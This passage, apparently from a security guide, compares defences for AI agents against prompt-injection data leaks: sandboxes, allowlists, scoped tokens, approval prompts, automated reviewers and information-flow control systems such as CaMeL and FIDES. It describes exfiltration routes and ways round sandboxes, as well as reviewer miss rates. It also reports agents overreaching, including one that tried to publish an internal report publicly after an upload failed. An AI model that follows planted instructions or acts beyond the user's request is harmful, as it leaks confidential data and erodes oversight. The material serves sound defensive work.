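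OpenAI's optional preset list for Codex contains 71 domains that developers commonly need, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. If these entries also cover subdomains, as GitHub's own allowlist entries do, the list permits access to Google Forms and to any server that an attacker rents under azure.com. The list would still have stopped the attack in OpenAI's bug report, because it doesn't include the receiving server.

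Narrower rules close some of these routes. PromptArmor advises allowing one exact host name instead of everything under a provider's domain. GitHub lets administrators give its Copilot agent access to a single folder of a site, so a company could allow its own packages without allowing the rest of the host.

The cloud version of Claude Code sends GitHub traffic through a separate proxy. According to Anthropic, this proxy handles GitHub API requests only for the repositories attached to the session, which should stop the agent from uploading to a stranger's repository through the API. But if an attached repository is public, anything the agent posts there is public too. The proxy has also become less strict. At launch, Anthropic gave the example of the proxy checking that the agent pushed code only to a chosen branch (a separate line of changes), but according to the current documentation,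 it doesn't limit which branches the agent can update.

Redirects are less of a problem for a proxy like GitHub's than for a filter that checks only the first address. If a permitted site redirects the agent to the attacker's domain, the agent has to open a new connection, and the proxy checks that one too. The proxy can't block the request when the permitted site fetches the attacker's page itself, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can take over a legitimate domain or an abandoned subdomain that is still on the allowlist.

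The filters themselves have also had flaws, which their developers later fixed.

These limits suit coding agents better than an assistant like Maria's. A programming project usually needs a few predictable sites, but email can go to anyone through the same mail provider. Even if her assistant's allowlist contained only that provider and the company's file store, the assistant could still email the contract prices to the impostor.

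### Why file access matters too

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox has to restrict both file access and network connections, because either restriction fails without the other. If network access is unrestricted, a deceived agent can read the user's SSH keys and send them away. An agent with unrestricted file access can break out of the sandbox and gain network access.

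An agent could get around a sandbox's network restrictions by adding a line to a file that the user's terminal runs whenever it starts. The next time the user opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox, with the user's full internet access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to its own settings and to such start-up files in the project folder, although the agent can write to most of that folder.

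Reading files is less restricted. By default, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the entire computer, including files that contain passwords. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of files to protect, so the user has to name them or turn on a broader block. GitHub's firewall leaves file access to other controls. In both cases, once a deceived agent has found a password file, the network limit may be the only thing preventing a leak, and the agent can get around it through any permitted site that accepts uploads.

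### Default settings and the tools they miss

The products differ in how much they restrict by default, and most of their network limits don't cover every tool.

| Product | Default network access for commands the agent runs | What the domain rules don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, cloud | None once the agent starts | Setup scripts |
| Codex, on the user's computer | None without approval | MCP servers, app connectors and browser use |
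| Claude Code, on the user's computer | No network limit, because the sandbox is off; most commands need approval | Built-in web tools, MCP servers and hooks, even with the sandbox on |
| Claude Code, cloud | Package registries and other listed domains | MCP connectors; GitHub traffic, which has its own proxy |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts, package and container registries, and similar sites | MCP servers and setup steps |
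| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Basic infrastructure, such as certificates and common package mirrors | Actions on GitHub, which have separate checks |
| Docker sandboxes | Any public site, but not private networks | Content sent to permitted sites |

The entry for Agentic Workflows comes from GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which describes an agent's default network access. Docker's terminology reverses the usual meanings, which can mislead someone comparing these products. Its "allowlist mode" permits everything except certain destinations, and its "denylist mode" blocks everything except certain destinations.

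Codex has the strictest defaults. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default but fairly strict once enabled, because its list of permitted domains starts empty. Users also have a practical reason to enable it, since Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced approval requests by 84% in its own use. But if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. It may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after asking. A company that relies on the sandbox should change the settings that allow these two behaviors.

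GitHub turns on Copilot's firewall by default. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot's pull request displays a warning with the blocked address and the command that made the request. The warning can alert a maintainer to an attack, but in a public repository it might also expose a secret that the agent wrote into the command, unless GitHub removes the secret first. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), administrators have been able to set the firewall and its allowlist for all of an organisation's repositories since April 2026. Otherwise, each repository has its own settings.

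The gaps in the last column matter most to people who use MCP. In Claude Code on a user's computer, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in web fetch tool follows separate permission rules, so it may still reach domains missing from the sandbox's list. Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, so a user who has sandboxed every command could still lose data through a malicious server like postmark-mcp.

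In the cloud version, MCP connectors work even if their domains aren't on the allowlist, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. This saves the user some configuration, but a session with a short allowlist may still be able to send data to every connected service. Anthropic recommends turning off connectors that a session doesn't need. OpenAI's *Permissions* likewise explains that Codex's domain rules apply only to sandboxed commands, while connectors, MCP servers and browser use have their own controls.

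Built-in search can also send data out when network access is off. Codex, for example, can search OpenAI's cache while its commands are offline, which sends the query to OpenAI. This is much less risky than contacting an unknown server, but a company that wants only its prompts to leave has to disable the search tool separately.

Local tools can be restricted by running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine with its own network allowlist, instead of sandboxing individual commands. The same limit then applies to the agent's web-fetching tool, local MCP servers and hooks. GitHub Agentic Workflows instead runs MCP servers behind a separate gateway, which logs the agent's calls to them.

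A local sandbox can't control a remote MCP server, because the server runs on someone else's computer. If Maria's company put her assistant in a container, it would have to allow the freight company's domain for shipping quotes to work. The proxy would then pass along a request to that domain even if it contained a contract price.

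## Limiting permissions and asking for approval

Where a network limit can't help, Maria's company could deny her assistant access to the contracts, or have someone check each message before the assistant sends it. These controls apply to the agent's accounts and tools.

### What a token allows

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. An agent usually gets its access from a token, and the token's limits hold even if an attacker has deceived the model. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds of token. A classic token can access all the user's own repositories and all those in the user's organisations. A fine-grained token covers one owner's repositories, and the user can limit it to particular repositories and permissions.

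GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but a developer can't use one to contribute to a public project they aren't a member of, or to work in two organisations at once. Developers who do either still need a classic token, which gives their agents far more access than the work requires.

Tokens can also expire. GitHub's templates for fine-grained tokens default to 30 days, though users can choose no expiry unless their organisation forbids it. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it doesn't stop a deceived agent from misusing a token immediately, while it is still valid.

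Separating reading from writing on GitHub takes two credentials, because write permission always includes read permission. GitHub Agentic Workflows give write permission to a separate job that publishes what the agent proposes. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, that job by default posts comments only on the item that started the run. This stops a deceived agent from choosing where to comment, but it wouldn't have helped in GitLost, where the attacker's own issue started the run.

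Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent has only a limited credential for Anthropic's GitHub proxy, which attaches the real token. An MCP server outside the sandbox can also make the authenticated request itself, which Anthropic notes avoids decrypting the agent's traffic. Either arrangement would keep the real credentials out of reach in an attack like Comment and Control, but would not protect the private files those credentials give access to.

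### Two triage agents

Suppose an open-source project wants an agent to label new issues. An attacker files an issue that tells the agent to find a customer list in the maintainer's private repositories and post it in a reply. Whether the attack can succeed depends on the permissions the maintainer has given the agent.

| Set-up | Private repositories it can read | What it can write | Worst result of the planted text |
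|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token for the maintainer's whole account | All of them | Anything the token's permissions allow, including comments | The customer list appears in public |
| Fine-grained token for one public repository, with write access to issues | None | Comments, new issues and labels | Spam or a misleading comment |
| Read access to the same repository, plus a tool that adds labels from a fixed list | None | Labels on the list | Wrong labels |

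The GitLost agent resembled the first set-up, but its broad access wasn't the default. GitHub explains that a workflow can read other repositories only if the team adds a token that covers them, so the safer version would have taken less work to set up. A team that has to use a broad token can still limit its agent to specific repositories with a setting described in GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*.

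The second set-up already prevents the theft because the agent has no private data to leak. The agent may still encounter other planted text, since every fine-grained token can read all public repositories on GitHub.

The third can't be built from a token alone, because GitHub has a single write permission for labels, comments and new issues. The tool has to separate these actions. In Agentic Workflows, a team can turn on only the tool for adding labels and list the labels it accepts. By default, the tool rejects labels that don't exist yet. If the team lets it create missing labels and accepts a pattern such as "team-*", the agent can write its own text after the hyphen.

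An agent restricted to a fixed list of labels can still leak a little information through the ones it chooses. If it can apply any combination of ten labels, it has 1,024 choices, which is 10 bits per issue. This is harmless when everything the agent can read is public, but an agent with access to private repositories could leak a password over many issues. Labels can also start other workflows. GitHub suggests blocking labels that begin with "~", which teams often use as triggers, because a deceived triage agent could otherwise start a second agent with more access.

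The narrow agent can't tell a user that a bug is already fixed or check a report against the company's private records, but that seems a small loss when the task is sorting issues.

### Read-only modes

Many MCP servers can run in a read-only mode, which removes the tools that change anything. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) quotes GitHub's documentation, which describes the mode as a strict filter that overrides every other setting, so the server leaves out write tools even if a user explicitly requests them. Hungerford and colleagues reported on the Model Context Protocol blog that about 17% of users turn this mode on. Some of the others may need write tools, for example to let an agent open pull requests.

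Since December 2025, users have also been able to select individual tools. Someone who only needs to read files and pull requests can load those two tools instead of all 27 in the groups they belong to. GitHub promoted this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but it also prevents a deceived agent from calling tools that aren't loaded.

A read-only tool can still send data, as a web-fetching tool does whenever it requests an address. GitHub's read-only tools send their requests to GitHub, where an attacker normally can't see them. But they can load private code into the context, and another server's tool can then send it out. GitHub's read-only mode also restricts only the MCP server. If the agent can run commands and the user has logged in to GitHub on the same machine, the agent may be able to post a comment from the command line.

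### Scanning for secrets

In August 2025, GitHub's remote MCP server began scanning the content of agents' tool calls to public repositories for passwords, keys and tokens. If it recognises one, it blocks the call and gives the reason. If planted instructions led an agent to paste an access token into a public issue, the server would return an error instead of posting the token.

According to GitHub's current documentation, the scan also covers private repositories that have its paid Advanced Security product. It is on by default and doesn't depend on the repository's security settings. A user whose secret is blocked can remove it and try again. If the repository or the user's account has push protection, GitHub's older check for secrets in uploaded code, the user can also bypass the block. Some bypasses are legitimate, such as for a fake key in a test, but the option leaves the final decision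 to someone who may be in a hurry.

GitHub (2026) made a second scanner generally available in May. It checks code before the agent commits it, but only if someone asks the agent to run it, so it mostly helps careful developers catch their own mistakes.

Both scanners look for recognisable credential formats, so they miss private prose and pictures like those that leaked in GitLost and PixelLeak. In its announcement, GitHub said the MCP scan "won't stop non-secret data leaks" or leaks through channels it doesn't check. Scanning is still worthwhile because a leaked key can give access to many other systems and the scan takes users almost no effort.

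### What a prompt should show

Another control is to ask a person for approval before the agent acts. To prevent leaks, the approval prompt has to show the destination, the audience and the exact content. Suppose Maria's assistant wants to answer a help-desk ticket. A prompt that reads "Allow reply_to_ticket?" shows her only the tool's name. A better prompt would name the supplier and the two other people copied in, and show the whole reply, including the line with a competitor's price.

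The audience is the hardest detail to show in an approval prompt because the tool call often doesn't contain it. The software has to look it up, for example by checking whether a repository is public. Hungerford and colleagues found that no MCP client showed tool annotations in its approval prompts. A prompt can also include content that is hard to see. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the stolen messages were off the edge of the window.

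### How often people check

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. Invariant Labs gave no figures in 2025 for how many users choose "Always Allow".

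An experiment in the second post is better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The figure may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than a real developer. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. A leak can also be harder to spot than a plainly dangerous command, because a public comment with one confidential sentence looks much like any other comment.

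Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, a sizable minority of staff using Codex had approved every command beginning with "python". This allows almost anything, including reading files and sending them over the network.

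### Automated approval

Both companies now offer a second model that approves or rejects actions in the user's place. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex. The agent works freely inside a sandbox. When it tries to act outside it, a separate agent reviews the action based on the user's request, the security policy and the likely effect.

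In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, uses a classifier to check each action that its simpler rules haven't already allowed. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Text planted in those pages or files therefore can't influence the classifier directly. If the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown site, the classifier can reject the call without access to the text that prompted it.

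| Test | Who ran it | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Anthropic | 17% |
| Auto mode, the 1,053 commands shown to testers | Anthropic | 11% |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections that ran code, stole secrets or uploaded data | OpenAI | 0.7% |
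| Auto-review, synthetic cases of an overeager agent | OpenAI | 9.7% |

Both reviewers do worse when the agent is overeager than when an attacker is directing it. With only 52 real cases, auto mode's true miss rate for overeager actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, an instruction to "clean up" a pull request doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the pull request's history. Accidental leaks like PixelLeak also require judging what the user approved, since the developers had asked for the screenshots to be shown to somebody.

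Auto mode has stopped at least one such leak at Anthropic. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Anthropic has since changed the classifier to check whether the destination of a code upload or pull request is public, private or trusted. A person would need the same information to make that decision.

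Auto-review looked less effective in an independent test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so Auto-review and its sandbox together stopped only about two thirds of otherwise successful attacks. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the result. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance to these attacks than of auto mode's effectiveness.

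Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a guarantee and that testers have misled it into approving commands. It also does not review what happens inside the sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But auto mode did better than inattentive people in the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that it allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110 dangerous commands, which is a reason to keep the other limits.

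### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes the means of sending data instead of judging each action. (GitHub's lockdown mode is a different feature, which filters what an agent reads.) OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the ChatGPT setting for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the features users lose when they turn it on.

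| Function | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for writing and code | Code that ChatGPT writes there can't use the network |
| Files | ChatGPT can't download files for analysis |
| Connected apps, on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections |

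Users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. The mode blocks several routes that earlier attacks used, such as loading images from an attacker's server and visiting a different page for each letter of the stolen data. Planted instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a cached page and make its answer wrong. Willison (2026), who is very sceptical of products that only detect attacks, wrote in *OpenAI Help* that the mode "looks really good to me".

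It doesn't affect Codex's network access, so a developer who turns it on in ChatGPT gets no extra protection for Codex. It also doesn't automatically disable every app in managed workspaces, because some work depends on them, so administrators have to choose which actions to leave on. OpenAI advises them to avoid write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky, but warns that the app can still supply the data an attacker wants.

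A user on a personal account can also turn the mode off for a single chat. This makes the mode more convenient, but the chat in which someone wants live browsing and connected apps may be the one that most needs protection. OpenAI says that most people don't need the mode.

### Asking only before publishing

The usual objection to all these controls is that they make agents tedious to use, and the evidence supports it. Users who face too many approval prompts stop reading them or turn them off, and a security setting that removes Deep Research and agent mode will appeal mainly to people with a lot to lose.

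Most actions probably don't need an approval prompt. Editing a file in a sandbox or running a test exposes nothing to outsiders. Actions that do expose information, such as posting a comment, inviting a guest or making a document public, are much less common for a coding agent. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar principle, in which everyday actions run freely inside fixed limits and riskier ones stop for review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, so he can read each review before it goes out.

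Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to rarer, more substantial questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they have noticed a danger, but they are at least reading it.

This policy works only if the software can detect when an action publishes something. A web request can carry data out without appearing to share anything, and a script can post a comment as one step among many. The sandbox therefore has to block network access by default and let the agent publish only through tools that require the user's approval.

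Approval prompts also suit Maria less well than a programmer, because her assistant's job is to write to people outside the company. If it answers 60 tickets a day, she will see 60 prompts, and by the last few she may be approving them as automatically as the testers did. To ask her less often and still catch the dangerous replies, the software would need to track which replies the assistant wrote after opening a contract.

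## Rules on where data may flow

Such tracking lets ordinary software apply a fixed rule about where data came from and who may receive it. The rule works even if an attacker has completely deceived the model, because the model is not involved in applying it. The simplest rules apply to a whole session, and finer ones apply to individual pieces of data.

### One repository per session

After demonstrating an attack on GitHub's MCP server, Invariant Labs published a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. A GitHub call violates the rule if it names a different repository or owner from an earlier call. In the demonstration, Claude would still have read the planted issue in the Pacman repository, but its first attempt to open a private repository would have broken the rule.

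The rule is easy to check, but it applies regardless of what the data is. It would stop a developer from copying a fix between two public projects, even though that leaks nothing. It also covers only a list of GitHub tools, so an agent could still read a private repository and post the contents to Slack.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to all the tools in a session. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties:

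- it can process untrusted input;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only if a person approves its actions or some other reliable check is in place. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private details. A person confirms every booking, and the assistant opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has written itself.

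An agent can also swap one property for another during a session, but only in one direction. It might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't safely regain that ability later in the session, because any instructions it picked up on the web are still in its context.

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter, such as those inside a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but developers now have to decide which systems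 matter. For example, an agent that can only comment on public issues has no secrets to leak, but a company might care a great deal about what the agent posts in its name.

Private data and external communication are the more troublesome pair for data leaks. The PixelLeak agents could have satisfied the Rule of Two and still published confidential screenshots, because they needed only a developer's request and the company's own code. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes.

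Maria's assistant needs all three properties every day, so under the Rule of Two she would have to approve every reply. A more precise rule could allow a reply about delivery dates but block one that contains a contract price.

### Labels for sources and readers

Information-flow control is a technique from the 1970s that labels each piece of data and checks the labels before the data goes anywhere. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents by giving each piece of data two labels. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists the people who may read it.

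When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter version of each label. It is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and its permitted readers are those who may read both:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Anything a model writes gets the combined label of everything in its context, because the software can't tell which parts influenced the model.

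Two rules prevent leaks. A call may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it, and untrusted content may not choose the recipients.

Suppose Maria tells her assistant to send the meeting notes to Bob. The notes are in a shared file that Maria, Bob and their colleague Chen may read. Someone has pasted in text from an outsider, including a line that gives the attacker's email address as Bob's new one.

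| What the assistant tries to send | Where it got the address | May every recipient read it? | Did trusted content choose the recipient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notes, to the planted address | The notes | No | No | Blocked |
| The notes, to Bob's real address | The company directory | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| The notes, to Chen, because the planted line names Chen | The notes | Yes | No | Blocked |
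| The notes and part of a contract that only Maria and Chen may read, to Bob | The company directory | No | Yes | Blocked |

In the first case, the software only has to detect that the address came from the notes and doesn't belong to a permitted reader. It doesn't have to recognise the planted line as an attack. The last case involves no attacker. The assistant tries to add part of the contract to be helpful, and the first rule stops it.

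Applying both rules strictly would also stop Maria from sending a contract to a new lawyer. Costa and colleagues describe a looser policy, robust declassification, which lets data go to a new reader if trusted content alone led to the call. This policy is based on the assumption that the user intended the release. That assumption is reasonable when Maria has named the lawyer, but it fails if the agent itself chose a public destination, as it did in PixelLeak.

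### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in March 2025, builds on the Dual LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model uses the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The privileged model never reads that text or the quarantined model's results. It refers to the results by name, for example by asking the software to display "email-summary-1".

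*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw that DeepMind found in this design. In DeepMind's example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the notes. The privileged model has to get the address from the quarantined model, which an attacker can deceive with planted text. The attacker can't add a step to the plan but can still redirect the document.

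CaMeL handles the same request in five steps:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. At the extraction step, the interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model. If the planted line deceives that model, it returns the attacker's address.
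4. The interpreter stores the address with a record of where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of CaMeL, calls these two parts of the record Sources and Readers.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. The address came from the notes and isn't one the policy trusts, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

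The attacker might instead plant a different document's name. CaMeL would then fetch the wrong document, but could send it only to someone allowed to read it.

DeepMind calls the records capabilities. In CaMeL, these are tags that travel with a value, whereas Hardy's capabilities were keys that a program needed to use a file.

The design also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model receives the user's request but none of the mail or files. The quarantined model has an easier task, so it could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. A password in a configuration file would then never reach an outside model developer.

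DeepMind's researchers reported that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark but said that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and may tire of the approval requests. Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI, but was "deeply nervous" about any scheme that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

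### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues introduced two months later, works more like an ordinary agent. Its planning model chooses one action at a time and can read trusted results before choosing the next. When a tool returns something that would make the context less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

The planning model can then pass the variable to another tool without reading it, ask a quarantined model a question about it, or open it. Opening it gives the whole context the stricter label, which may rule out later actions.

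| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | A model that receives only the user's request and writes the whole program first | A model that chooses each action after reading the results that the software lets it see |
| Who reads untrusted text | A quarantined model without tools | Usually a quarantined model; the planning model can open the text at the cost of a stricter label |
| Where the check happens | In the interpreter, before each tool call | In the software that runs the agent's loop, before each tool call |

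Suppose Maria asks for a summary of her three latest emails and wants it sent to Bob on Slack. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, has the quarantined model summarise them into a second variable, and sends the summary to Bob. Maria chose the recipient in her request, so text planted in the emails can't redirect the message. It could still spoil the summary, for instance by getting the quarantined model to return nothing. If the emails are confidential, the software also has to check that Bob is allowed to read them.

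### The 2025 results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, with and without the rules. The completion rates come from runs without an attack and are averaged over the benchmark's four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 152 | 84% |
| Basic, with rules | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 61% |
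| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly, such as attacks it counted as successful even though the rules had blocked the tool. AgentDojo's own count was three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on.

The rules alone stopped the attacks. FIDES helped the agent complete more tasks under those rules, and the paper emphasises this gain of about 8 percentage points over the basic agent. A company running an unprotected agent would care more about the fall in task completion from 84% to 50%. The paper's introduction puts the loss from hiding text from the planning model at only 6.3%, but its detailed results show a loss of 23.7 points before the software applies any rules.

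Some of this loss came from the model. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust level of its context. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are now old, so these rates probably understate what FIDES could achieve today. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

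Better models won't recover all of the loss, because some of the blocked tasks conflict with the rules. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid.

The finding that no attacks succeeded depends on how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no planted text could carry a trusted label. This was a fair test of whether the software enforces its rules, but companies have to label their data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

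### Deployments and successors in 2026

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an attack on an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A planted issue tricks the agent into opening a file of passwords. FIDES lets the agent open the file but labels its contents private. When the agent then tries to post them in a public comment, FIDES blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

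By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model. This requires a second model call whenever the agent needs to process the text, and the main model then works from summaries instead of the original. Every tool call also needs some extra processing. Microsoft gives no figures for these drawbacks and advises against using FIDES for agents that have no powerful tools or use only trusted data.

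A session can also become stuck, because once an untrusted issue is in the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer removes the issue. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that further reading can't fix this kind of block. Each new item can shrink the set of permitted readers but never expand it, so if Bob isn't already in the set, reading more won't add him.

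Their system, APPA, offers other ways to continue. A person or a fixed rule can approve one exact call without loosening the labels for later ones. Trusted software can remove the confidential parts. The agent can also read the material in a temporary branch, a copy of the session whose context the software later discards. The branch returns only an answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a list, and the main session keeps its original labels. Maria's assistant could open a contract in a branch to check whether a delivery date was correct, then answer the supplier from the main session, which never contained the price.

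APPA checks what a call is about to read as well as what the agent has already read. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it in one operation. A check based only on the context would allow this, because the ledger isn't in the context when the call begins.

In tests on two sets of simulated tasks, APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of the work, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If those runs were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate would be at most about 0.23%, with 95% confidence. As with FIDES, the result depends on the developer correctly declaring what each tool reads and sends.

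### Wrong labels

Labelling mistakes can silently remove the protection. In Microsoft's framework, a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. If the file-reading tool in the GitHub example had no label, the passwords would count as public and the framework would allow the comment. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. APPA instead treats unlabelled data as unknown. The agent can use the data, but if a later check depends on the missing label and nothing can supply it, the software blocks the call.

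Broad labels cause errors too. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later post about joint work with GitHub, explains that GitHub's MCP server can now label the content it returns. Anything in a public repository counts as public and untrusted, while a private repository's content counts as private and trusted. A rule then stops an agent that has read both kinds from posting in public, which would have prevented the theft that Invariant Labs demonstrated.

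But private repositories can contain outsiders' text, for example when an employee pastes in a customer's bug report. Instructions hidden in the report would be labeled as trusted. Because the rule blocks only a mixture of private and untrusted content, it would also have let the PixelLeak agents publish their screenshots if they had read nothing from outside.

Labelling too much as confidential is the opposite problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels are no longer useful for telling data apart. Maria's freight quote is a small example, because her assistant needs an order's dimensions from a contract. If the label covers the whole contract, the software can't send the freight company the dimensions, just as it can't send the price.

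The software could have a quarantined model extract the weight and let only that number leave. FIDES supports such policies, which treat an answer as less risky if its form limits how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. But a price is also a number, and any price below $10,000, to the cent, fits in 20 bits. If the quarantined model confused the two figures, or planted text misled it, the price could leave in the weight field. Separate labels for each part of the contract would prevent this, but somebody would have to create them.

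### Services that hide their audience

The rule about readers works only if the software can find out who will receive the data. An email lists its recipients, but a call to post in a Teams channel contains only the channel's identifier. In Microsoft's prototype, the policy for that tool retrieves the channel's members from the Teams server, then compares them with the message's permitted readers. If some members aren't permitted readers and untrusted content has influenced the agent, the software prompts the user and lists the people who would gain access.

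The lookup has to succeed every time and include everyone who can read the data. A help desk ticket might list the customer but not the people who get copies by email. The audience can also grow after the check, for instance when someone joins a channel later and reads its history. Kravchenko and colleagues' system does not model changes to external access lists. When the audience is unknown, the safe choice is to treat the destination as public, as Microsoft suggests for links to sites outside an approved list.

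### When untrusted text determines the next step

Hiding text from the planning model works well when the user's request already determines the steps, but badly when the next step depends on the text. For example, a request to "go through my inbox and deal with anything routine" requires steps that depend on the content of each email. Costa and colleagues found this kind of dependence in 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks.

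FIDES lets the planning model learn very little from untrusted text. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date, time and guests into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without reading it. The untrusted text still influences the plan, but a yes or no can't contain instructions. An attacker can still get a false meeting added to the calendar, and if the invitation goes to guests named in the email, the rule about readers has to cover them too.

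Maria's assistant could choose an action for each email from a fixed list, such as "answer a delivery question", "forward to accounts" and "leave for Maria". The attacker could influence which action it chose but couldn't add "send the contract prices" to the list. A longer list would make the assistant more useful but also give the attacker more choices.

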